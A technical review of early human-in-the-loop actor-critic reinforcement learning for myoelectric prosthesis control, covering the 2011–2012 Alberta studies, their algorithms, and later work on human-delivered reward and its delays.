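# Patrick Pilarski's early human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning for prosthesis control, 2011–2012

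## The control problem and the learning methods behind the studies

In 2011 and 2012, a group at the University of Alberta in Edmonton, Canada, studied how a powered artificial arm could learn from the person using it. Patrick Pilarski was the first author on most of the papers. Thomas Degris and Richard Sutton worked with him on the algorithms. Sutton had co-written the standard textbook on reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error to maximise the expected sum of future reward). Michael Dawson and Jason Carey came from mechanical engineering. The Glenrose Rehabilitation Hospital, also in Edmonton, contributed patients and clinical expertise. It had already worked with Dawson on an inexpensive robot arm for practice after surgery, described in *The Development of a Myoelectric Training Tool for Above-Elbow Amputees* (Dawson, 2011).

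In the group's first study a person trained a simulated arm by pressing keys for approval and disapproval. The following year the group turned to signals that users produce anyway while they operate an arm, above all their switching between joints. The work appeared in five conference papers:

- June 2011, International Conference on Rehabilitation Robotics (ICORR): Pilarski, Dawson and colleagues, in *Online Human Training of a Myoelectric Prosthesis Controller via Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, trained the simulated arm.
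- June 2012, International Conference on Biomedical Robotics and Biomechatronics (BioRob): Pilarski, Dawson and colleagues, in *Dynamic Switching and Real-time Machine Learning for Improved Human Control*, predicted which joint a user would want next.
- June 2012, American Control Conference: Degris, Pilarski and Sutton (2012), in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Action in Practice*, compared learning algorithms on standard test problems and a wheeled robot, with no prosthesis involved.
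- 2012, the IFESS conference on electrical stimulation: Pilarski, Dawson and colleagues (2012), in *Towards Prediction-Based Prosthetic Control*, predicted muscle signals, joint angles and grip force, with able-bodied participants and one amputee.
- 2012, AAAI Fall Symposium: Pilarski and Sutton (2012), in *Between Instruction and Reward*, argued for switching as a way of directing a learning machine.

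### Steering an arm with muscle signals

A contracting muscle produces a small electrical signal that electrodes on the skin can pick up. Myoelectric control uses these electromyographic (EMG) signals to steer a powered prosthesis. *Upper limb prostheses* (Fricano, Viva and colleagues, 2026) describes the conventional hand, in which two electrodes in the socket sit over a pair of opposing muscles. Tensing one muscle closes the hand and tensing the other opens it. With proportional control, a stronger contraction gives a faster movement or a firmer grip.

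One pair of muscles is enough to control one function, but the higher the amputation, the more functions the prosthesis should have and the fewer muscles remain to provide signals. A person who has lost a hand below the elbow usually keeps a good part of the forearm muscles. A person with an above-elbow amputation needs a working elbow and wrist as well as a hand, but typically has only the biceps and triceps left as signal sources. After amputation at the shoulder, no arm muscles remain. Independently movable functions, such as elbow bending or hand opening, are called degrees of freedom. This report also calls them "joints" below where the distinction doesn't matter.

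Manufacturers deal with this by letting the same pair of muscles drive one joint at a time and giving the user a switch that moves control to the next joint in a fixed cycle. The switch may be a mechanical toggle, a third muscle, or a brief tensing of both control muscles at once, which clinicians call co-contraction. To pick up a ball, the user might bend the elbow, switch, turn the wrist, switch again and close the hand. Reaching a joint three places along in the cycle takes three switches in a row.

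This eats time. In the BioRob experiment Pilarski and colleagues found that a typical change of joint took one to three seconds, and Pilarski and Sutton later added up the total: a skilled non-amputee spent 10.4 of 20.7 minutes switching. That is one person on one task that demanded a lot of switching, so nobody should read it as the share of an amputee's day. But users complain of the same thing. In *Users’ and therapists’ perceptions of myoelectric multi-function upper limb prostheses*, an interview study from 2019, nearly all participants named switching as a major problem, and described the contractions it requires as slow, unreliable and mentally exhausting. (Seven of the 15 users were nonetheless satisfied with conventional control as a whole.)

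Surgeons can create new places to read a signal by attaching nerves that once served the missing limb to other muscle, a procedure called targeted muscle reinnervation. Even so, most amputees still needed some form of switching in 2012. The mismatch persists, and in 2026 Fricano and colleagues still list mode switching and unstable muscle signals among the main limits of myoelectric prostheses.

### Classifiers that stopped learning

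Researchers had applied machine learning to this problem since the 1970s, mostly using classifiers. The user makes known movements while a computer records the muscle signals, and each stretch of the recording is labeled with its movement, such as "close hand". An algorithm extracts features from the signal and learns which features go with which label. The trained classifier then translates each new slice of muscle signal into one of the labeled commands. Several standard methods, including linear discriminant analysis, support vector machines and neural networks, do this well and are fast enough for live use, producing a decision every 250 milliseconds or less.

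Very few of these controllers could keep learning once the user took the arm home. In their IFESS paper, Pilarski and colleagues describe the usual practice as calibrating the system offline and then leaving it largely unchanged during regular use. As the user sweats, the electrodes shift and the muscles tire, the signals drift away from those recorded for calibration. The system then had to be recalibrated, typically with a clinician or technician. Some adaptive controllers existed by 2011, but setting one up for a new patient took expert knowledge of that patient's physiology and of the device.

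A second difficulty is that a user may have a goal that is not on any list of gestures. The example in the ICORR paper is "zip up my new backpack". Better calibration would not solve this problem. Even in the clinic, it is hard to translate such a goal into control settings, and most users had no way to improve the controller on their own.

Pilarski and colleagues drew three open problems from all this:

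1. how to translate several overlapping muscle signals into usable commands for an arm with many functions;
2. how to fit the controller to each patient automatically, without constant manual adjustment, retraining and spells of reduced function;
3. how to keep improving control from the patient's own feedback.

Five months later, on 18 November 2011, Pilarski named three "missing elements" in the field in a lecture at Chiba University in Japan, *Real-time Machine Learning for Assistive Medical Robotics* (Pilarski, 2011). The first was real-time machine learning, with algorithms that adapt during use. The second was generalised interfaces, where person and machine start from a blank slate and work out their collaboration as they go. The third was "data-respecting" pattern analysis, where the learner receives all the available signals instead of a few that an expert has selected beforehand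 as important.

The 2011 list sets out what patients need, while the Chiba list is closer to a specification for a method and is more debatable. Starting without prior knowledge saves the expert's time, but the learner then has to get its knowledge from the user, who must spend time training it and deal with its early mistakes. The group also departed from the rule against reducing the data. In the ICORR study, it combined four muscle signals into two because this made learning faster, although the controller could also learn from all four.

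Pilarski argued against relying on experts because, as arms gain functions and users differ more from one another, it becomes very hard to determine the "correct" thing to do. A classifier needs the correct answer for every training example, whereas reinforcement learning needs only a judgement of how well the arm is performing.

### Reinforcement learning, with an elbow as the example

In a simple case, an artificial arm has a motor at the elbow, and the user wants it to bend when the biceps tightens. Every few milliseconds, the learning algorithm reads the elbow's angle and the strength of the muscle signals, which together make up the state, s. It then sends the motor a speed, which is the action, a. A moment later it receives a number, the reward, r, which might be 1 if the elbow is now where the user wants it and 0 if not. The policy is the rule for choosing an action in each state,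 and the algorithm learns by changing the policy to get more reward.

Bending an elbow takes many small steps, and the early ones earn nothing. For this reason the learner does not chase the next reward alone. It tries to maximise the expected value of the discounted return:

Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + …

The return is the sum of future rewards, with the next reward counted in full, the one after it multiplied by γ, the one after that by γ², and so on. The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1, and it determines how far into the future rewards carry significant weight. With γ = 0.99, a reward that comes 100 steps after the next one counts for about 37 per cent of its value. With γ = 0.9, it counts for almost nothing.

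The value of a state, V(s), is the return the learner can expect from that state if it keeps to its present policy. It has no way of knowing this number at the start, so it guesses, and corrects the guess at every step by means of the temporal-difference (TD) error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s′ is the state that follows s. The TD error is the reward that has just arrived plus the discounted prediction from the new state, minus the prediction from the old one. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the learner predicted a return of 5. The elbow moves a little and no reward comes, but the prediction from its new position is 6. The TD error is then 0 + 5.4 − 5 = 0.4. A positive error means things are going better than expected, and the learner can act on that before it has received any reward.

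An actor-critic learner divides this work between two parts. The critic makes the predictions and so produces the TD error, while the actor holds the policy. A positive error makes the actor more likely to repeat its last action in that state, and a negative error makes it less likely to. An actor can also learn from rewards without a critic, but it then needs far more experience because its estimates of which way to change the policy are much noisier. Degris and colleagues measured the difference on a standard toy problem in which an underpowered car has to get up a hill and loses one point per time step. The best actor without a critic lost an average of about 3,300 points per attempt, compared with 340 with a critic.

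It fell again, to 189, when they added eligibility traces. An eligibility trace is a fading record of recent states and actions. At each step the whole record shrinks by a fixed fraction, and the current state and action go in at full strength. When a TD error arrives, the learner applies it to everything in the record in proportion to what is left of each entry. If the elbow reaches its target, the motor commands of the last few steps share the credit, and a command from a minute ago gets next to none. (How much a trace helps depends on the problem. A toy car is some distance from an arm, but delayed reward is common to both.)

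Joint angles and muscle signals vary continuously, so the arm is hardly ever in exactly the same state twice, and a table with one entry per state would be useless. Tile coding turns the continuous signals into a long list of on/off features. It works like a sheet of graph paper with elbow angle along one side and biceps signal along the other. The current state falls into exactly one square, which is "on" while the rest are "off". Several more sheets are laid over the first, each shifted slightly. Similar states then share most of their squares and very different states share none, so what the learner finds out in one state carries over only to similar ones.

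For the toy car, Degris and colleagues used ten such grids, each ten squares by ten, and one feature that is always on. That makes 1,001 features, of which exactly 11 are on at any moment. The learner makes a prediction by adding up 11 weights, and it would still add up only 11 if the squares were much finer. It also doesn't have to store past experience. Both properties are important for a prosthesis, which has to learn within milliseconds on whatever small computer fits inside it.

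The r in the TD error does not have to be a reward. If r is a joint's movement instead, the system can use the same calculation to learn to predict that movement. The general value functions in the 2012 switching work are based on this idea.

### Earlier learning controllers

Several groups had come close to what the Alberta researchers wanted, and the most similar work was a Japanese project on prosthetic hands. Nishikawa (2001), in *On-line learning method for EMG prosthetic hand control*, built a classifier that kept learning during use, guided by the amputee's own evaluation of the hand's movements. It distinguished six forearm motions with 89.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 80.3 per cent for a conventional offline method. Its accuracy was 79.3 per cent with signals from the shoulder muscles, which an above-elbow amputee would have to use. In an earlier version, described by Nishikawa,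 Yu and colleagues (2000) in *On-line Learning Based Electromyogram to Forearm Motion Classifier with Motor Skill Evaluation*, the operator added training examples by hand and the system discarded others automatically. Online learning from a user's judgement was therefore not new in 2011, but the Japanese system only chose motions from a fixed repertoire. It did not learn through trial and error how fast to drive each joint.

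Tomoya Tamei and Tomohiro Shibata did use trial and error. Their robot arm learned to help a person lift an object, using the person's muscle signals to adjust its policy directly. This is a "policy gradient" method, the family that includes actor-critic learning. The person was able-bodied and the robot was a partner in the task, so the study did not address replacing a missing arm.

The closest algorithmic precedent came from functional electrical stimulation, in which a controller sends current into a paralysed person's muscles. In 2009 Thomas, Branicky and colleagues, in *Application of the Actor-Critic Architecture to Functional Electrical Stimulation Control*, applied an actor-critic learner to a simulated arm with two joints and six muscles. They first trained the learner on 550,000 examples to imitate an existing hand-tuned controller, then changed the arm to see whether it would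 adapt. When they gave the biceps a constant unwanted pull, as spasticity does, the score dropped from −0.21 to −0.65 (closer to zero is better) before any further learning. With many settings, the learner then recovered much of the loss. Stability was harder to achieve. With fast learning, performance improved at first, but then the arm began to swing back and forth around its target, even when the arm had not been changed.

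At every moment, their reward formula subtracted the squared error in the joint angles and a small penalty for muscle effort, with a weight that the researchers had set by experiment. Such a formula works only if the target joint angles are available in advance. They are in a simulation, but a user reaching for a backpack zip has no target angles to type in.

Pilarski and colleagues' main complaint about the earlier work was that users could not change the reward to suit their needs on a given day. Most of the actor-critic systems they reviewed used a reward fixed in advance, based on expert knowledge or measured error in the arm's position.

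In 2009, Jack DiGiovanna and colleagues presented a brain-machine interface in which the user and the learning algorithm adapted to each other as they worked toward a common goal. The Alberta group expected something similar with muscle signals. Users would produce cleaner signals with practice, and the controller would learn better from them. The ICORR experiment could not test this because it trained the arm on recorded muscle signals, which could not improve with practice. It could, however, test whether a reward from a person would work in place of the formula. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone had already trained software agents that way, in a framework named TAMER, and the Alberta group now tried human-delivered reward on an arm.

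## How the 2011 controller learned to move the arm

Pilarski and colleagues first tested whether their learner could do the task with a simple programmed reward, then had a person give the rewards. Both experiments used the same simulated arm, muscle recordings and algorithm.

The simulator copied the dimensions and joint geometry of the AX-12 Smart Arm, a low-cost robot about half the size of a human arm. The learner controlled two of the robot's five joints, the ones that bend the wrist and elbow. It sent each motor a speed between −1,023 and 1,023, where the sign gives the direction.

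### From four electrodes to 101 active features

The muscle (EMG) signals came from electrodes over the biceps, the triceps, and the muscles that bend and straighten the wrist. A raw EMG signal swings rapidly above and below zero, so the researchers took its absolute value and smoothed it with a running average in which each new reading counted for 5 per cent. They then subtracted the triceps signal from the biceps signal, and the wrist-straightening signal from the wrist-bending one, to get one "differential" signal for each joint. The learner's state consisted of these two signals and the current angles of the wrist and elbow, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

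The learner needs the joint angles because it outputs speeds rather than positions. A tense biceps should make a straight elbow bend quickly, but the same muscle signal should produce no movement once the elbow reaches its target angle.

Tile coding turned the four numbers into on/off features, using grids with four dimensions instead of the two of a sheet of graph paper. The coarsest grids divide each input into 5 intervals, which gives 5⁴ = 625 cells. Finer ones divide it into 8, 12 or 20. With 25 slightly shifted copies of each grid and one feature that is always on, the total is:

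25 × (5⁴ + 8⁴ + 12⁴ + 20⁴) + 1 = 4,636,426

With one cell on in each grid, 25 × 4 + 1 = 101 features are active at any moment. The coarse grids let the controller apply what it learns in one state to a wide range of similar states, and the fine ones let it make precise distinctions. The finest grids use the most memory, accounting for 4 million of the 4.6 million features.

The exponent in the formula is the number of inputs, so combining the muscle signals reduced the number of features. With all four signals separate, the state would have six numbers and the same grids would produce about 1.7 billion features.

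### How the learner picks a speed

A motor can turn at any speed in its range, so the learner does not choose from a list. At each step it draws a speed for each joint at random from a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The mean of the curve, μ, is the learner's current best guess. The standard deviation, σ, sets how far it strays from that guess to try something else. Both depend on the state:

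μ = w_μ · x(s)

σ = 1,023 × exp(w_σ · x(s))

Here x(s) is the list of features, w_μ and w_σ are lists of weights, and the dot product adds up the weights of the features that are on. The exponential keeps σ positive, and the researchers also kept it from falling below 1.

All weights start at zero, so μ is initially 0 and σ is 1,023 in every state. The arm moves erratically at first. Roughly one command in three falls outside the permitted range, and the simulator clips it.

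In a 1992 article, *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, Williams pointed out that giving the mean and the spread separate weights lets the learner control how widely it searches independently of where it searches. Gullapalli had explored a scheme of this kind in 1990.

### What happens in one update

The critic has its own weights, v, and its prediction for a state is v · x(s). After each command a, the TD error is therefore:

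δ = r + γ v · x(s′) − v · x(s)

This single number drives three corrections. In each, the first line updates an eligibility trace, e, and the second changes the weights.

**The critic's prediction**

e_v ← λe_v + x(s)

v ← v + α_v δ e_v

**The mean**

e_μ ← λe_μ + (a − μ) x(s)

w_μ ← w_μ + α_w δ e_μ

**The spread**

e_σ ← λe_σ + [(a − μ)²/σ² − 1] x(s)

w_σ ← w_σ + α_w δ e_σ

The step sizes α set how much the weights change in each update. They were 0.1 for the critic and 0.01 for the actor, each divided by the 101 active features so that the combined change doesn't depend on how many features are active. The trace decay λ was 0.3, so traces fade very quickly, and less than 3 per cent of an entry remains after three steps, or 15 milliseconds. The critic, whose discount factor γ was 0.99, handles longer delays.

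The wrist and the elbow each have their own mean and spread, but they share one critic, one reward and hence one TD error.

Suppose that in the first step the learner draws a speed of 300 for the elbow and receives a reward of +1. All predictions are still zero, so the TD error is 1. Each of the 101 active critic weights rises by 0.1/101, so the predicted value of the state rises by 0.1. The mean rises by 0.01 × 1 × 300 = 3. For the spread, the bracket is 300²/1,023² − 1 = −0.914, so the exponent falls by about 0.009 and σ drops to about 1,014. A reward of −0.5 would reverse each of these changes and halve its size.

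| | Before | After reward +1 | After reward −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted value of the state | 0 | 0.1 | −0.05 |
| Mean speed μ | 0 | 3 | −1.5 |
| Spread σ | 1,023 | about 1,014 | about 1,028 |

The mean moves toward an action that turned out better than expected and away from one that turned out worse. Williams described how the spread changes. A good action within one σ of the mean narrows the search, because the learner has found it close to its best guess, while a good action further out widens the search. Bad actions have the opposite effects.

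"Good" here means better than the critic predicted. This comparison matters because, as Williams found in simulations, σ can shrink to zero before the mean reaches any peak if the rewards are never negative and the learner doesn't compare them with a baseline.

### The missing 1/σ²

The standard mathematics gives (a − μ)/σ² as the term for the mean, but the 2011 algorithm uses (a − μ). Degris and colleagues explained the reason a year later. Dividing by σ² makes the corrections grow as σ shrinks during learning, and they saw this cause instability. A typical action lies about one σ from the mean, so with a TD error of 1, the mean would shift by roughly 0.00001 when σ is 1,023 and by 0.01 when σ is 1. The corrections would be a thousand times bigger just as the policy was settling down.

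To fix this, they followed Williams's suggestion and multiplied the step size by σ², which cancels the division. The mean then moves 1 per cent of the way toward the action for each unit of TD error, whatever the size of σ.

The evidence for the remedy is mixed. On a pendulum swing-up task, it raised the average reward per step from 0.53 to 0.79, where 1 would be a pendulum standing permanently upright. On the toy car, it increased the average loss from 189 to 308 points per attempt. *Simultaneous Control and Human Feedback in the Training of a Robotic Agent* (Mathewson and Pilarski, 2016) used a later version of the prosthesis algorithm that multiplied the correction of the spread by σ² as well. That can work when the actions are small numbers, such as the paper's elbow movements of at most 0.05 per step. With the 2011 settings, the first reward in the example above would have immediately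 reduced σ to its minimum.

### One subject, two recordings

The muscle signals came from one able-bodied person. Every ten seconds, this person received a cue to reach, relax or retract the arm. To reach or retract, they strongly tensed either the biceps and the wrist-straightening muscles or the triceps and the wrist-bending muscles. Each of the three postures had target angles for the elbow and wrist. The researchers made two recordings of about five minutes each, on different days. They trained the learner on one and kept the other for testing.

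Testing on a different day was sensible, since EMG signals change between sessions. But the muscles always worked in the same pairs, so the recordings contain little more than three patterns, one for each posture. They can't show whether a user could bend the elbow and wrist in any combination, as someone wearing a two-joint arm would want to.

The learner trained on the first recording repeatedly, with one update for every 5 milliseconds of data. For 100,000 steps it controlled only one joint while the software moved the other through its normal range. Then the joints swapped roles, and finally the learner controlled both. Pilarski and colleagues found that training in these stages took less time and made the later experiment easier for the human trainer.

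### The programmed reward

In the first experiment, the reward was +1 whenever both joints were within 0.1 radians (just under 6 degrees) of their targets, and −0.5 otherwise. An elbow 7 degrees off target therefore resulted in the same −0.5 reward as one 70 degrees off. This is much cruder than the error formula in the electrical-stimulation study by Thomas and colleagues, where a smaller error always gave a better score.

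The critic learns to estimate the discounted reward that will follow from each state. With γ at 0.99, staying on target forever would be worth 100, staying off target forever would be worth −50, and states from which the arm will soon reach the target fall in between. Once the critic has roughly learned these values, a movement in the right direction produces a positive TD error even though the immediate reward is still −0.5.

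Training lasted 750,000 steps, which is a little over an hour of muscle signal, or about a dozen passes through the recording. The researchers then stopped the learning and ran the finished policy on both recordings. On each, the two joints stayed inside their target zones for most of the evaluation period.

The paper plots the joint angles over two and a half minutes but reports no average error, no percentage of time on target and no comparison with a conventional controller. It shows that a yes-or-no reward was enough for the controller to learn the task, but not how well the arm would compare with what patients already had.

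The paper also plots μ and σ, though only for a run from the second experiment, in which a person gave the reward. The learned speeds came in short bursts that moved the arm from one posture to the next, with stillness in between. σ had dropped to about its minimum of 1 in the relaxed posture, but it was still in the hundreds for the other two, which made the arm jitter.

### Does the spread respond to change?

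Pilarski and colleagues also claimed that σ would help the controller adapt to changes in the arm or in what the user wants. After such a change, the old behaviour no longer earns the expected reward, so the TD error grows, σ grows with it, and the learner explores again. They suggested that a prosthesis could adjust this way to the small changes of daily use without a trip to the clinic.

The 2011 experiments did not test this, and the formula supports it only in part. The bracket (a − μ)²/σ² − 1 averages zero over the actions the learner draws. About two thirds of them land within one σ of the mean and make the bracket negative, while the rest make it positive by larger amounts on average. So if a change makes every action fall equally short of the expected reward, the corrections to σ cancel out on average. σ rises steadily only if actions far from the mean do better than those close to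 it. A learner whose σ has shrunk to 1, on a scale that runs to 1,023, hardly ever tries actions far from the mean.

Degris and colleagues tested the idea on a physical three-wheeled robot. The robot had to spin on the spot until one of its wheels reached a set speed. It lost a point for every step this took and was also penalized for the electric current it drew, so it had to balance finishing quickly against using less power. The learner was nearly the same as the 2011 one and also applied the σ² correction only to the mean, but it controlled a single motor command.

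Pilarski and his colleagues first tested whether the controller could learn in real time. Over 800 attempts, which took less than 15 minutes on average, the robot learned workable policies whether it updated every 10 or every 250 milliseconds. With the faster cycle, it ended with significantly more reward (six runs each) and got up to speed sooner while using less current. This is encouraging for a prosthesis, where the learner has to keep up with a moving person.

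For the second test, the robot began with its wheels off the ground. After 200 attempts, the researchers set it down on the floor, where it had to move its own weight against friction. The reward dropped sharply, then climbed steadily over the remaining 600 attempts. σ rose markedly after the move and fell as the robot learned a new policy. In one run, σ rose again near attempt 600, when the learner found a better way to accelerate. This second rise fits the formula well, because an action further from the mean had turned out to be better.

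This is evidence that σ can respond to an unannounced change, but it comes from two runs. Degris and colleagues also did not run a version with a fixed σ, which might have recovered just by updating its mean, so it is unclear whether the wider search caused the recovery.

Later work gives stronger evidence of recovery in general. Elsayed, Lupu and colleagues (2024), in *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works*, had a simulated walking robot learn on a floor that switched between grippy and slippery every 2 million steps. Their actor-critic, which also learns from each moment as it comes, did at least as well on every return to a surface as on the previous visit. They do not identify which part of their method is responsible. Results with robot arms are more relevant to a prosthesis, but they are weaker. Vitchutripop, Quarles and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Streaming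 Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning*, first trained simulated robots in the ordinary way and then changed something without warning. A four-legged robot could often relearn its task with a disabled leg or on a slippery floor. In tasks where robots handled objects, recovery was limited in the more complex settings, and performance tended to decline over time.

### More than two joints

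A modern prosthetic arm has many more than two joints, and Degris and colleagues did not think the method could scale "as such" to a large number of simultaneous actions. They gave no reason, but the shared TD error is a likely one. If the elbow moves correctly and the wrist does not, both are updated with the same error, and with ten joints it becomes very hard to tell which of them caused it. Tile coding is also a problem, because each joint angle added to the state multiplies the number of cells.

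The doubt still applies to the 2012 algorithm, but less so to related algorithms. Deep neural networks learn their own features, so they avoid the rapid growth in grid cells. In *Deep Policy Gradient Methods Without Batch Updates, Target Networks, or Replay Buffers*, Vasan, Elsayed and colleagues (2024) found that a plain step-by-step actor-critic fails when combined with such networks. It did nearly as well as their new method once they kept its inputs and TD errors on a steady scale. Elsayed and colleagues got an actor-critic to learn 50 simulated control tasks with the same settings, and then to learn on a physical walking robot with eight joints. The robot needed about ten hours to learn to face in a given direction, which is far more practice than a patient could be asked to supervise.

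Pilarski's own group used a simpler method. Vasan (2017), in *Teaching a Powered Prosthetic Arm with an Intact Arm Using Reinforcement Learning*, controlled wrist bending, wrist rotation and hand opening by giving each joint a separate learner and a separate reward, so an error in one joint didn't reduce another joint's reward. This method requires the correct angle for every joint at every moment. Participants supplied those angles by making the movement with their other arm, fitted with a sensor glove and a motion sensor on the wrist.

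## Training the arm by approval and disapproval

In the second ICORR experiment, a person gave the reward instead of a program. They watched the simulated arm on a screen, with a 3D model of the target posture superimposed on it. They pressed one key to give the learner a reward of +0.5 and another to give −0.5. If they pressed nothing, the reward was 0. The training went through the same stages as before.

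Pilarski and colleagues report that each run of 300,000 steps took less than ten minutes of the person's time. But at 5 milliseconds per step, a run covers 25 minutes of muscle signal. Either the simulator played the recording at more than twice its normal speed, or the person took part in only some of the run.

The finished controller followed the target angles for most of the evaluation period, on both the training recording and the one from a different day. With further training, the arm held the reaching and retracted postures more steadily and moved more crisply between postures. The run with human feedback was 40 per cent as long as the one with the programmed reward. The researchers chose both run lengths and published no error figures for either, so the shorter run doesn't show that the person taught the arm faster.

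In some postures the arm consistently settled a little too high or too low. Pilarski and colleagues attributed these offsets largely to the trainer, who judged the arm's performance by eye and personal preference. They saw this as an advantage, since users can adjust a controller to their own taste if it reflects its trainer's decisions. But the trainer in this experiment was supposed to match a posture shown on the screen, so an offset could just as well be an error that the trainer didn't notice or didn't bother to correct.

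### What the trainer taught

Pilarski and colleagues concluded that a user could teach an arm a specialised movement just by judging its attempts, without knowing which motor commands the movement takes or how the muscle signals relate to it. Clinical staff would need less knowledge of biology, mechanics and computing to set up a new device. This would be especially useful after targeted muscle reinnervation, when the signals come from unusual places. As far as the researchers knew, theirs was the first myoelectric controller to learn new movements online from only a single number supplied by the user.

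Nobody in the experiment was using a prosthesis, and no amputee took part. The muscle signals came from a recording, so the trainer only had to watch and press keys. A real user would have to tense the right muscles while watching and judging the arm.

The researchers, rather than the trainer, chose the three target postures and showed them on the screen. Someone who wants to zip up a backpack has no such picture to compare the arm with, and may know only that the zip hasn't moved.

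The experiment does support the narrower claim that the learner could be trained with occasional key presses from someone who could see whether the arm looked right. The learner never received the target angles or a measure of its error. Learning without them is a necessary first step toward goals that nobody can write down as a formula.

### Rewards that arrive too late

People take 0.3 to 0.8 seconds or more to press a button in response to something they see, according to Jagodnik, Thomas and colleagues (2017) in *Training an Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning Controller for Arm Movement Using Human-Generated Rewards*. At normal speed, the 2011 controller issues another 60 to 160 commands in that time. Its eligibility traces fade within a few steps, so the feedback mostly applies to commands the person had not yet seen when they decided to press.

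Pilarski and colleagues knew about the mismatch and tried to bridge it by stretching each reward over the steps that followed:

rₜ₊₁ = 0.01rₜ + r_h

Here r_h is the reward from the keys, which is 0 when nobody presses one. As printed, the rule barely prolongs a reward. A reward of 0.5 falls to 0.005 after one step and to 0.00005 after two, so it has practically vanished after 10 milliseconds. In total, the trace adds about 1 per cent to the original reward.

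Yet the researchers report that without this extension the TD error stayed high and the controller did not settle on an accurate policy. It is hard to see how an extra 1 per cent could make that difference. Perhaps the 0.01 is a misprint. With a factor of 0.99, for example, a reward of 0.5 would still be worth 0.18 after half a second. This is speculation, and Mathewson and Pilarski printed the same rule with the same 0.01 in 2016, which is some evidence against it.

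A slower decay would not have solved the problem, because the rule spreads the reward over the arm's next actions, while the person is judging what the arm did half a second ago.

The training probably worked because the arm spent most of its time holding a posture. The person in the recording changed posture only every ten seconds, or 2,000 steps. If the arm is in the right place when the trainer decides to approve, it is probably still there when the key press arrives, so the reward goes to nearly the right state. The critic can then credit movements toward that posture without any key press, as it did with the programmed reward.

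This explanation is an inference that the 2011 experiment did not test, but it fits the behaviour of later trainers. In *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Human Control and Feedback*, Mathewson and Pilarski (2017) found that people gave noticeably less feedback while the target arm was moving and tended to wait until the robot was stable. Judging by their comments, participants seem to have first trained the robot to hold still and only then worked on the changes between positions.

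If late rewards were useful because the arm held each posture for a long time, key presses may be a poor way to teach more fluid movement. Pilarski and colleagues expected their method to extend to continuous movement with little or no change to the learner, with the user rewarding the arm whenever its speed and direction were right. But both may have changed by the time the reward arrives. If the arm overshoots and the trainer presses the disapproval key half a second later, the penalty may apply to the correction instead of the overshoot.

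### Inconsistent trainers and TAMER

Pilarski and colleagues warned that when a distracted trainer stops approving of a good movement, the learner cannot distinguish this from a change of mind. The researchers expected prolonged inconsistency in the reward to widen the controller's search, which could degrade a policy that had been working well. One remedy would be to switch learning off after training, but they thought it would be much better to find a way to keep the reward consistent while the person is busy with something else.

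In TAMER, the framework that Knox and Stone published in 2009, the learner uses the trainer's past feedback to build a model that predicts how much the trainer would approve of each action in each state. It then picks the action with the highest predicted approval. Because the learner can still use the model when the trainer gives no feedback, it does not have to treat silence as a reward of 0.

TAMER also deals with the delay more directly, by assigning each piece of feedback to a window of earlier time steps, whereas the 2011 rule passed it on to later ones. At the 2011 controller's speed, and with the reaction times above, TAMER would assign a key press mainly to the commands issued 60 to 160 steps before it. The window is still based on a guess about how fast the trainer reacts, but it at least covers the movement the trainer saw.

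Pilarski and colleagues cited TAMER and left a detailed comparison of ways to distribute human reward to future work. Vien and Ertel soon combined TAMER with an actor-critic learner and, according to Jagodnik and colleagues, successfully trained the combined system on two computer games with continuous actions.

### Judging the arm while controlling it

In their 2016 study, Mathewson and Pilarski gave one person both jobs. A 28-year-old man wore an armband of muscle sensors and bent and relaxed his wrist in time with the right arm of a small humanoid robot. The controller had to make the robot's left elbow follow its right one, and the man could press keys to approve or disapprove. Each run lasted up to 40,000 steps, about 20 minutes. The researchers compared four rewards:

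- a fixed reward of +1 near the target angle and −0.5 elsewhere;
- the same +1 near the target, with a penalty that grew with the error elsewhere;
- key presses alone;
- key presses added to the fixed reward.

Key presses alone gave the worst results, which Mathewson and Pilarski attributed to noise in human feedback and possibly to errors in the decay rule. Adding key presses to the fixed reward looked more promising, with a smaller average error than in simulated runs that used only the fixed reward. This is only a hint, because the study had one subject and used a mixture of simulated and physical robots. The researchers also found that controlling and judging the robot at the same time took a lot of concentration.

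For the 2017 study, Mathewson and Pilarski recruited 13 people and used a simulation of the same robot. Each person did three runs of about five minutes, in random order. In one run they controlled the robot with their muscles, in another they judged it while a simulated muscle signal controlled it, and in the third they did both.

Mathewson and Pilarski suggest in their abstract that people give less feedback when they also have to control the robot. Their results support this only weakly, because participants tended to make fewer key presses but the difference was not significant. The muscle signals did not get significantly worse either, although they seemed to become more variable. Several participants said it was hard to concentrate on both tasks, and some participants' robots did worse when they did both.

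The robot learned about equally well in all three conditions, including the one in which nobody pressed a key. A programmed reward penalized the robot in proportion to its error throughout the study, which made the task easy enough to learn without human feedback. The study therefore offers mildly encouraging evidence that people can give feedback without spoiling their control, but no evidence that the feedback taught the robot anything. Participants who gave the most feedback did tend to end up with better-trained robots, perhaps because the key presses helped, or perhaps because these participants also paid more attention when controlling the robot.

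### Rating a movement once it is over

Jagodnik and several of the researchers behind the 2009 electrical-stimulation study dealt with the delay by letting each movement finish before it was rated. Ten people with no neurological impairment watched a simulated arm reach for a target. The arm had two joints and six muscles, three of which had half their normal strength to imitate wasting after paralysis. Each reach took two seconds, and the person then had four seconds to rate it from −2 to +2.

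The learner received the rating, multiplied by 20, at the last time step of the reach. This supplemented an automated reward based on the hand's distance from the target and on muscle effort. The learner began by imitating a conventional controller whose settings the researchers had optimised.

Each person rated 2,500 reaches in five sessions of about an hour. Jagodnik and colleagues then stopped the learning and tested the controllers on 500 new reaches. A reach counted as a success if the hand was in the target zone for at least the last 100 milliseconds.

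| Controller | Successful reaches |
|---|---|
| Conventional controller, no learning | 43.0% |
| Trained with human ratings | 98.26% |
| Trained with ratings from an algorithm | 99.20% |

The algorithm rated each reach by whether the hand stayed on target and how far it overshot. Its advantage over the human trainers was small but statistically significant. Jagodnik and colleagues therefore recommend first training the controller in simulation on computed ratings, then using the patient's own ratings to fit it to their preferences.

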